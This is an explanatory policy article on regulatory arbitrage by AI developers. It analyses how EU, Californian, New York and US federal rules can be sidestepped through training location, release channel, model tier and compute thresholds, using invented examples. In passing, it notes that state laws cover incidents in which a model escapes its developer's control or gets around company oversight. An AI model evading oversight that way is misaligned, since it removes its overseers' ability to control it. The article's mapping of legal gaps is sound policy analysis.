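# Regulatory Arbitrage by AI Developers Across Jurisdictions, Release Channels and Model Tiers

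## What regulatory arbitrage means and how rules reach an AI developer

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, lets developers in most of the world download its Llama 4 artificial intelligence (AI) models and build on them. For models that handle images as well as text, the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* withholds that right from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. A firm in Texas may therefore sell customers in Munich a product built on a model that a Munich firm may not use.

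Regulatory arbitrage means rearranging an activity so that a stricter rule no longer applies, while the activity and its risks stay much the same. In trading, arbitrage is buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. In regulatory arbitrage, the price difference comes from a difference in law. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, describes it as a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its legal treatment. Other writers use the term much more broadly. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds "scant agreement" on what it covers, and warns that using it for every kind of legal avoidance feeds the belief that all regulation is futile.

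Regulatory arbitrage requires two conditions, according to Riles (2014), in *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage*. Two versions of an activity must do the same job, and the law must treat them differently in a way stable enough to plan around. In Riles's example, an investor in a swap, a contract in which two parties exchange payments, gets the same thing whether the bank books it in New York or in Dubai, but different laws apply. The saving must also exceed the cost of the arrangement, such as finding an adviser with a Dubai office. Riles calls the swap example jurisdictional arbitrage, because it depends on a difference between two places. Categorical arbitrage depends on a difference between two legal categories and can happen inside one country, as when a company offers what a bank offers without legally being a bank.

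Shortly before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms and conditions so that its American headquarters, rather than its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, counts this as arbitrage because the users stayed where they were but came under a less strict privacy law.

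### What arbitrage is not

Illegal evasion means breaking a rule that still applies. A developer evades a rule if it trains a model above a legal threshold and reports a lower figure, but it breaks no rule by planning a smaller model to stay below the threshold. Some conduct falls between the two, and Pollman calls it "avoision", a word borrowed from the legal scholar Leo Katz.

Plain compliance changes the activity in the way lawmakers intended, as when a developer runs required safety tests or removes a dangerous feature. It can be hard to distinguish from arbitrage, because a company that builds a weaker model to stay under a legal threshold may also have built a safer one. In that case, lawmakers got much of what they wanted, even if the company never filed any paperwork.

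Companies also relocate for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as cheap electricity and access to chips and engineers. To an outsider, such a move can look exactly like regulatory arbitrage.

Competition between governments happens when lawmakers loosen a country's rules, or promise not to make any, to attract investment. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, interpret US Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 this way. The order rescinded several Biden-era safety measures, and they describe it as a possible invitation to companies to shift operations to the United States. A company that accepted the invitation to escape a stricter rule elsewhere would be engaging in arbitrage. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) warns that the two together can make avoiding safety rules a competitive advantage.

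Lancieri and colleagues also distinguish arbitrage from market withdrawal, as when Google and Meta left China rather than comply with its censorship laws. Unlike a company engaged in arbitrage, one that withdraws gives up its customers. Llama 4 doesn't fit neatly into either category. Meta gave up its European licensees, but according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page, a company based outside the EU may still sell Europeans products that contain the model, and may even have developers in its EU office work on them.

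### The technical terms

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of words, predicts the next one, and repeats this until it has produced an answer. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. Pre-training is the long first phase, in which the developer adjusts the weights using an enormous body of text, often with images and sound. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later phase that adapts the model to a particular use, such as conversation. It starts from existing weights, so anyone who has them can do it, including a company that never paid for the pre-training. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request.

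Regulators and researchers count training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25, and 10,000 such chips would need about twelve days. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the total by ten, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP used a tenth of the computation of one trained with 10^25.

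A release channel is the way a model reaches its users. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download and run them. With API-only access, users' programs send requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API), and the weights stay private. A developer can also put the model inside an app, restrict access to selected users, or keep the model for its own staff.

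These channels leave the developer with very different amounts of control. Once someone has downloaded Llama, Meta cannot see what they type into it or what comes out, whereas a developer can see both when people use its model through an API. Anthropic first shared its Claude Mythos model only with selected organisations, then released a more guarded version, Fable 5, to the public. Three days later the US government ordered both offline worldwide, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). The order could work because users had never held the weights, while nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. Mythos and Fable also illustrate model tiers. A model's tier is its place in its developer's range, whether flagship, smaller version, preview or restricted version.

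### Triggers and the four shifts

A trigger is the fact that brings a developer or a model under a rule. The main ones are these:

- Place of training: the rule covers models that developers train within a territory.
- Place of sale: the rule covers anyone who offers a model to users in a territory, wherever the training happened.
- Release channel: duties differ according to whether the developer publishes the weights, sells access to them or keeps the model in-house.
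- Compute: the rule begins at a fixed amount of training computation, a compute threshold, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act.
- Model capability: the rule begins once a model can do certain things, for instance give real help with a cyberattack.
- Company size: the rule covers developers above a certain revenue or spending, whichever model they release.

Most of these facts are stand-ins for harm, which nobody can observe before a model is in use. Lawmakers therefore write rules around something that officials can check in advance. Compute is easy to count but only loosely connected to harm, while capability is much more closely connected but much harder to measure. Lawmakers have not agreed on which to use. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US state bills with foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, points to disagreement over key definitions and scope. The same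 model can therefore be covered by a rule in one place and not in another.

Because a rule's trigger differs from the harm the rule is meant to prevent, a developer can try four shifts. It can train abroad, which helps if the trigger is the place of training. If the trigger is sale, training abroad achieves nothing unless the developer also gives up the market. It can release open weights if the law treats published models more leniently. It can offer the model only through an API, or only to selected users, if duties begin with wider publication. It can also keep training compute below a legal threshold. In Riles's terms, training abroad is jurisdictional arbitrage and the other three shifts are categorical.

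Displacement is the observable shift of an activity to another place, release channel or model tier after a rule constrains the first one. The term is neutral about motive and harm. A company may move for other reasons soon after a law passes, which is displacement without arbitrage. Arbitrage can also occur without visible displacement, because a company that planned around a rule from the start has no earlier arrangement to change.

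### Three tests for an alleged case

An accusation of regulatory arbitrage involves three claims that must be tested separately: the activity moved, the rule was the reason it moved, and the regulated risk moved with the activity rather than disappearing.

The movement test requires a baseline. A new data centre abroad is weak evidence of movement if the company's sites at home are growing just as fast, and stronger evidence if the company cancelled plans to build the same centre at home.

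The cause test produces the most argument. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which obliges the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms, and said it would have to open user data to competing assistants without adequate protection. Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, reported the European Commission's reply that nothing in the act stops Apple from launching products and that the choice was Apple's alone. Both statements can be true, because a rule may forbid nothing and still make a launch unattractive. A better test is whether the company would have done the same without the rule. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* says Europeans would still get Siri AI on Mac computers and on Apple's headset. The Commission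 has designated the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad under the act, but not those of the Mac and the headset. Because Apple withheld Siri AI only on the designated systems, there is fair evidence that the rule mattered, though this leaves open whether Apple could have found a way to comply.

The risk test is about where the harm would land. In 2008, trades by the London office of a subsidiary brought the American insurer AIG close to failure. Riles recounts that US regulators had had little power over those trades, but the risk stayed in the United States, where taxpayers became liable for $182 billion. Riles also argues that not every legal difference is worth defending. If national accounting customs differ only by historical accident, a trader who works around them may benefit everyone. In a case that fails the risk test, a company may still have avoided a rule, but the public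 has lost little.

Suppose Country A requires outside safety tests for every model trained within its borders with more than 10^26 FLOP. Larch, a company in Country A, has always trained its models there. Three months after the law takes effect, Larch trains its next model, at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, in Country B, where electricity costs less. It then sells access to the model to the same customers in Country A.

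Larch clearly moved the training of its large models to Country B. It can attribute the move to cheaper electricity, but power was already cheaper there during all the years when Larch trained at home, and Larch still trains its small models, which the law does not cover, in Country A. Neither fact is conclusive, because large models use more power and so benefit more from cheap electricity, but together they make the law the likelier reason. The same people in Country A still use the same model, and nobody outside Larch has tested it, so the risk remains and the move is regulatory arbitrage.

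Now suppose that Larch stays at home and trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a little under half of what it had planned. The cause is easier to establish, because a company would have few reasons other than the law to stop just below the threshold, but the risk is harder to assess. If the smaller model can do nearly everything the larger one would have done, Larch has avoided the tests with little reduction in danger. If it is much weaker, the law has reduced the danger even though no one ran the tests.

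### What each kind of evidence can show

Legal texts show whether a gap exists. If Country A's law had covered every model on sale there, training in Country B would have brought Larch no relief, and the accusation would fail regardless of electricity prices. The texts don't show whether a company used the gap. Economic theory helps predict who would use it by comparing the saving with the cost of the move. Technical experiments help mainly with the risk test, because they can measure how much capability a model loses when its developer trains it with less computation.

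Statistics are best at showing that activity has moved. They can also help show why it moved when a rule has a sharp threshold. An excess of cases just below the threshold and a shortage just above it is hard to explain except as a response to the rule, and economists have studied this pattern in finance and labour law. Release records are weaker evidence of cause. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and lists 68 that reached the EU or the UK late or not at all. The researchers tentatively named regulation as the main cause of 56. The dates are facts, but the causes are the researchers' judgement from public sources. A list of delays also cannot show whether a missing model would have harmed anyone.

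Case reports provide the best evidence of motive because they include companies' own statements. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) quotes Meta's July 2024 statement that it would not release an upcoming Llama model in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". This is direct evidence on the cause test, but Meta was in open dispute with the regulators it blamed.

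## What EU law covers and what it leaves out

The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) has been in force since August 2024. Much of it concerns AI systems, finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, which companies use to build such products. That chapter's duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that developed the model and offers it under its own name.

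The chapter leaves several terms vague. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, interprets them. The Commission alone enforces the chapter, so its interpretation is important, though not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, so a developer who relies on a gap in the guidelines takes a legal risk.

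The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech falls outside the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models because its task is too narrow. A model below the threshold can still be covered if it handles a wide range of tasks. Training a model with one billion weights takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. Such a model is small by current standards, so no developer of a leading chatbot could stay below the threshold.

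### Sale in Europe is the trigger

The chapter applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. In EU law, placing a product on the market means first making it available in the Union. This includes giving a model away in the course of business.

A developer's duties under the EU AI Act do not depend on where it trains its model. A company that trains a model in Texas and sells it in France has the same duties as one that trains and sells it in France. Training abroad therefore gains nothing if the model is still sold in Europe. A company that trains in Paris and sells only in Brazil has none of these duties. Because the duties begin when a model is first released in the EU, a developer can avoid them by withdrawing from the European market or postpone them by delaying release there.

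A developer outside the EU usually cannot avoid EU duties by selling through another company. If it supplies a model to a second non-EU company, which builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market from the time of that sale, with the original developer as its provider. The developer can avoid this only by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market, including for products that contain the model. The duties then pass to the company that sells the product.

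Meta's licence for Llama 4 probably does not amount to such an exclusion, because it still lets firms outside the EU sell Europeans products that contain the model. On the Commission's interpretation, Meta would then remain the provider.

For AI systems, Article 2 of the Act (reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) also covers companies outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU.

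### What the open-source exemption lifts

A developer's duties depend on the category of its model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they are as follows:

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Ordinary model under an open-source licence | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
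| EU representative, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Many open-weight models don't qualify for the open-source exemption. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights together with information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission rules out licences that permit only research, forbid redistribution or require extra permission above a certain number of users. A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model, or hosts it only on its own website and earns money there from advertising. It may restrict dangerous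 uses and verify who its users are, but not in a way that discriminates unfairly, for example by country of origin. A licence that withholds rights from Europeans is therefore very unlikely to qualify.

The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and economic growth, and that publishing the weights already provides much of the transparency that the paperwork is for. But weights do not reveal what data the developer used or how it dealt with copyright, so the duties on those two points remain.

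The second reason also explains why the exemption ends at systemic risk. Evaluation, risk mitigation and incident reporting address the danger a model poses, and releasing its weights does not make it less dangerous. Opening the weights saves a developer from preparing two sets of documents and paying for a representative, but it means giving up licence fees, and it saves nothing if the model poses systemic risk. The exemption therefore gives a large company little reason to change release channel.

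### The systemic-risk category, step by step

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model enters the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also enters the category if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Because high-impact capabilities are hard to measure in advance, the EU AI Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, this total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by another model).

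*Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives a developer two weeks to report a model after it crosses the compute threshold, or after the developer knows that it will. Developers reserve chips long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the model's total compute before the run starts. A developer may therefore have to report a model before it exists. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking the total for as long as the model is in use.

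The developer can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. It must show that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk, because it regards safeguards as part of managing a risk that still exists. Evidence that the model is less capable than its training computation suggests, such as benchmark results, is more likely to succeed.

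This right to rebut becomes more useful over time because the Commission does not regard "most advanced" as a fixed level. The developer of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP may have a good case once the leading models are far ahead of it. That reduces the advantage of staying just below the threshold, although a developer that does so avoids the whole procedure.

Keeping a model below the threshold does not guarantee that it avoids the systemic-risk rules, because the Commission can still designate it as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Once six months have passed, the developer may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

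Designation still leaves the developer with two advantages, however. The duties begin when a model crosses 10^25 FLOP, but for a designated model they begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. The developer also does not have to notify the Commission about a model below the threshold, because on the Commission's interpretation only computation currently triggers that duty. For a very capable model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, officials would have to notice the capabilities from published test results or from the panel. This matters because developers can make models more capable in ways that use little training computation.

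Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary, and to add benchmarks. The European Parliament or the national governments, acting through the Council, can block a change within three months. A developer that plans a training run around the threshold therefore risks having it change, though it was still 10^25 FLOP in the July 2026 text of Article 51.

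### APIs, selected users and internal use

Under the AI Act, a developer places a model on the market when it offers the model through an API or as a download, builds it into a chatbot, or copies it onto a single customer's computers. Restricting access to an API therefore does not reduce the developer's obligations under the Act.

Restricting access to a model avoids EU obligations only if the selected users are outside the EU. The definition of placing on the market sets no minimum number of customers, so a developer that offers a model to just five banks in Frankfurt has placed it on the market. Offering it only to five banks in New York would not count, provided that nothing those banks sell in the EU contains the model.

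The law is less clear about internal use. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that its developer uses to screen job applicants in Germany would be an example.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, describes an exception for internal use. It applies only if the internal process is not essential to a product or service for others, does not affect anyone's rights, and does not use a systemic-risk model. As written, the exception therefore excludes the most capable models.

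Recital 97, the passage of the Act's preamble from which this exception comes, also excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development and prototyping before placing them on the market. If engineers in California use an unreleased model to write the code for its successor, the company can argue that this is development work and that nothing has reached the European market. But the recital also states that systemic-risk models must always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but create no duties of their own, so a court would have to decide which sentence prevails.

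Early notification narrows this gap for models that developers plan to release in Europe, because the Commission should learn of them before anyone can use them, even inside the company. The legal basis for any duty is weak for a model that the developer never intends to offer there. Keeping a model in-house outside Europe offers the largest legal gain of any change a developer could make without altering the model's capabilities.

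### When another company trains the model further

Many companies take an existing model and train it further for their own purposes. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes a provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's capabilities, generality or risk. The rough test is whether the further training used more than a third of the original training computation. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model.

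A company whose changes to a model are large enough to pass the test must document only those changes and the data used for them. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the company takes on the systemic-risk duties for the new version, including notification. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were large enough to pass.

The threshold does not apply to the original developer. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, and it treats everything the developer does to the model afterwards as part of the same model. The law firm Orrick also notes in *EU Commission* (2025) that the threshold applies only to downstream companies.

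### A worked example at 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose Larch, the invented company from before, pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and sells access to it in the EU. The total is below 10^25, so Larch has only the ordinary duties. Six months later it decides to improve the model with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training.

The one-third test applies to other companies, so it doesn't matter that Larch's additional training uses well under a third of the original amount of compute. For Larch, the two amounts belong to one model and add up to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the 10^25 threshold. The model crosses the threshold halfway through the additional training, when Larch has used 1 × 10^24 of the 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

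Larch has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when it knows its model will cross the line, which in practice is when it commits to the plan. If Larch had planned both stages from the start, it should have notified the Commission before pre-training began. It can argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced, but unless and until the Commission agrees, it must evaluate the model, manage its risks and report incidents from the moment the model crosses the line. If Larch had released the first version under an open-source licence, it would also lose the open-source exemption.

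Suppose that Birch, an independent company, obtains the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model and gives it the same 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training. That is less than a third of the original amount (3 × 10^24 FLOP), so Birch does not become a provider. The result could be the same model, but nobody has to notify anyone.

According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, the Commission's April 2025 draft guidelines would have extended the systemic-risk duties to a company in Birch's position if it knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, that the combined total exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The final guidelines apply those duties to a modifier only if the original was already a systemic-risk model.

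If Larch hired Birch to do the training, it would still count as Larch's own, because the law attributes training done on a developer's behalf to that developer. A sister company that bought the model and improved it for its own customers would be a harder case. The Commission decides such questions case by case and gives importance to who controls the model's weights. Article 51 also refers to the cumulative computation used to train a model, without limiting it to one company's share, so a court might count Larch's computation toward Birch's total.

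### Dates, penalties and the 2026 amendments

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them, and its AI Office promised to work with companies that had signed a voluntary code of practice and were still implementing it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to PPC Land. As of December 2026 these powers are four months old, so most of the company behaviour on record dates from before fines were possible.

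Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the broad definition of a model covers later training, a developer could argue that an improved version of an old model keeps the 2027 deadline, whereas a new pre-training run would create a new model that must comply immediately.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed other parts of the AI Act. Rules for high-risk AI systems in areas such as hiring now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law start in August 2028. The omnibus did not amend Articles 51 to 55, which contain the compute threshold, the designation power, the open-source exemption and the main duties of model developers.

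The amended wording closed one possible route for arbitrage inside the EU. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises many of those that a developer builds on its own model. Under the old wording, a company might have moved a product to a national regulator by having one subsidiary develop the model and another develop the product. The AI Office's exclusive authority now covers products built on the model by any company in the model developer's corporate group, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and products already under EU safety law.

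## What US and Chinese rules cover and what they leave out

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's. A few states have binding safety rules for developers of the most capable models, while the federal government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements. China regulates services offered to the public, largely regardless of the size of the model behind them.

### Two earlier American attempts

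President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to report how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found, but they did not need permission to train or release a model. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP at the time.

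Training a model abroad would probably not have exempted an American company from the detailed reporting rules that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, because they covered US companies' foreign branches as well as anyone located in the United States. The department never finalised the rules. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, President Trump revoked the executive order behind them on his first day back in office in January 2025.

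California came closer to imposing real obligations with SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill would have applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned such a model would have been covered if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

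The early draft in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) addressed that objection by also covering models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. If better methods let a developer match that performance in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the draft would have covered the new model, but the final bill would not.

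The cost test, by contrast, would have narrowed the bill's coverage over time. As computing gets cheaper, a training run of 10^26 FLOP eventually costs less than $100 million, and the resulting model would no longer be covered even though it is no less capable. Replacing the performance clause with a cost threshold made the rule clearer, because a developer can estimate its costs before training but cannot be sure how well the model will perform. However, the change also removed the only part of the bill that would have kept pace with technical progress.

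### Two tests in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to match California's law more closely.

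*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) and the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) define two categories of developer in the same way. A "frontier developer" has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or has started training one and intends to use that much. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

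The compute threshold in both state laws is ten times the EU's. If Larch trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it has systemic-risk duties in the EU but none under either state law.

Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a model when it releases one and report serious safety incidents. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which both laws define as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Qualifying incidents include those in which a model gives expert help with a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report to the state on the risks of internal use.

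The civil penalties also apply only to large developers, although smaller companies that train frontier models have duties under both laws. California's penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and New York's can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' analyses. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced the spending test with the revenue test. If Larch had spent $300 million on training and earned $80 million from customers, it would have been a large developer under the first test but not the second, since money from investors does not count as revenue.

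The affiliate rule stops a rich company from escaping the large-developer duties by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no revenue, because the law adds together the revenues of all companies under common control. But an investor that puts billions into a start-up without controlling it is not an affiliate, so the start-up is judged on its own revenue. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue jumps from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 does not become a large developer until 2028.

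### What counts towards 10^26 FLOP

Both laws count computation cumulatively, as the EU does. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) or other material modification. Neither law mentions computation used to generate synthetic data, which the European Commission does count.

The rules are less clear when two companies share the training of a model. Suppose Larch pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it to Birch, an independent company, which trains it with another 2 × 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and seems to be a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to cross the threshold, and neither company fits that definition. On a literal reading, the model therefore has no frontier developer.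 A court might avoid that result, since the act requires courts to interpret it liberally.

New York's wording leaves less room for this argument. It defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert, so Larch and Birch could count as one developer if they had planned the work together. SB 53 has no such definition, and its affiliate clause adds up revenue but not computation. Sister companies that split a training run could therefore make the same argument as Larch and Birch, although a court would probably be less sympathetic to them.

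Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, leaves a larger gap because the small model can gain much of the larger one's ability. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to JD Supra, but neither the amended act's definition nor SB 53 mentions them. A large developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could distil its flagship into a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP without having to publish a risk assessment for the smaller model.

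The European Commission can add a capable model that falls below its threshold, but neither state's definition allows officials to do so. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

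### Release channels and internal use

Neither of the American state laws has an open-source exemption. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so a frontier developer has the same obligations whether it publishes the weights or sells access through an API.

Developers also gain little by restricting access, because selected customers are third parties too. The exception is access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A genuine safety test by outside experts qualifies, but so might a long preview in which selected customers give feedback while using the model for real work. Neither law limits how long an evaluation can last or explains how to determine the main purpose of access.

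These laws go further than the EU's on internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how the company manages the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, unless it arranges another schedule. These duties apply whether or not a model is released, so a developer that keeps its best model in-house avoids the public report required at release but must still send the state the confidential summaries.

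Companies that only host or build on other people's models have no duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This matters most for open weights. If a foreign developer published a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and ignored California's rules, a cloud company in San Francisco could run the model for thousands of customers, and the state would have nobody it could easily hold responsible for the model's safety report. Under the original RAISE Act text from the New York State Senate, anyone who bought all the rights to a frontier model took over the seller's duties. The amended definition applies to whoever trained the model.

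### Leaving the state

A developer probably could not avoid SB 53 just by moving its headquarters from San Francisco to Texas. The act applies to frontier developers and contains no clause limiting it to companies, training runs or users in California.

California cannot regulate every developer in the world. A court needs some connection between the company and the state, and the US Constitution limits a state's control over business conducted entirely elsewhere. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although most of the farms were in other states. A developer that still sells to Californians would have difficulty showing that its case is different, but one that had given up all its offices and customers in the state would have a much better argument.

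New York's RAISE Act explicitly covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. That includes a model trained in Texas and sold to one hospital in Buffalo, and probably an unreleased model used by engineers in a Manhattan office. But the clause applies to each model separately, so the act would not cover a developer's newest model if the developer sold only older models in New York and kept the newest one for staff in other states. California's internal-use duties would still apply to the newest model if the company were subject to California's law.

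AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and CSIS notes that it requires outside audits. California and New York require large developers only to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. A developer could therefore avoid more regulation by staying out of Illinois than by staying out of New York, but avoiding all three laws would mean turning away customers in three large states.

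The federal government could make such a move unnecessary. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker national one, developers would face lighter rules without changing anything themselves, which would be deregulation rather than arbitrage.

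### Voluntary review in Washington

The president's order of 2 June 2026 created a form of federal review before release. It encourages developers to give the government early access to powerful models but expressly rejects mandatory licensing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The order followed the arrival of models, such as Claude Mythos, that can find and exploit serious software flaws on their own.

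The order's trigger is the term "covered frontier model", which it does not define, as the law firm Steptoe points out. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify based on their capabilities. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* adds that participating developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Because officials judge which models qualify, a company cannot train a model to fall just below a fixed threshold, but it has no need to, since it can decline to take part.

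Declining may still be risky, because developers have reason to stay on good terms with a government that ordered Mythos and Fable offline later in June. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary commitments on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The six have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitments cover only the companies that signed, which leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, although both also train large models.

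### Three federal proposals

Three proposals in Congress would write federal oversight of frontier AI into law. None has been enacted as of December 2026, and unpassed bills lapse when the congressional term ends in early January. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three and reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The comparison gives no compute or revenue figures for the proposals, but it shows which event would trigger the regulator's involvement.

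The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original version, introduced in July, tied duties to the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A draft law from June, the Great American AI Act, used California's $500 million revenue figure, ArcaMax reported. It would also have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

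Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would verify the model's safety. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Because approval would be required only for release, developers would have a reason to keep their strongest models in-house for longer, while still using them to speed up their own research.

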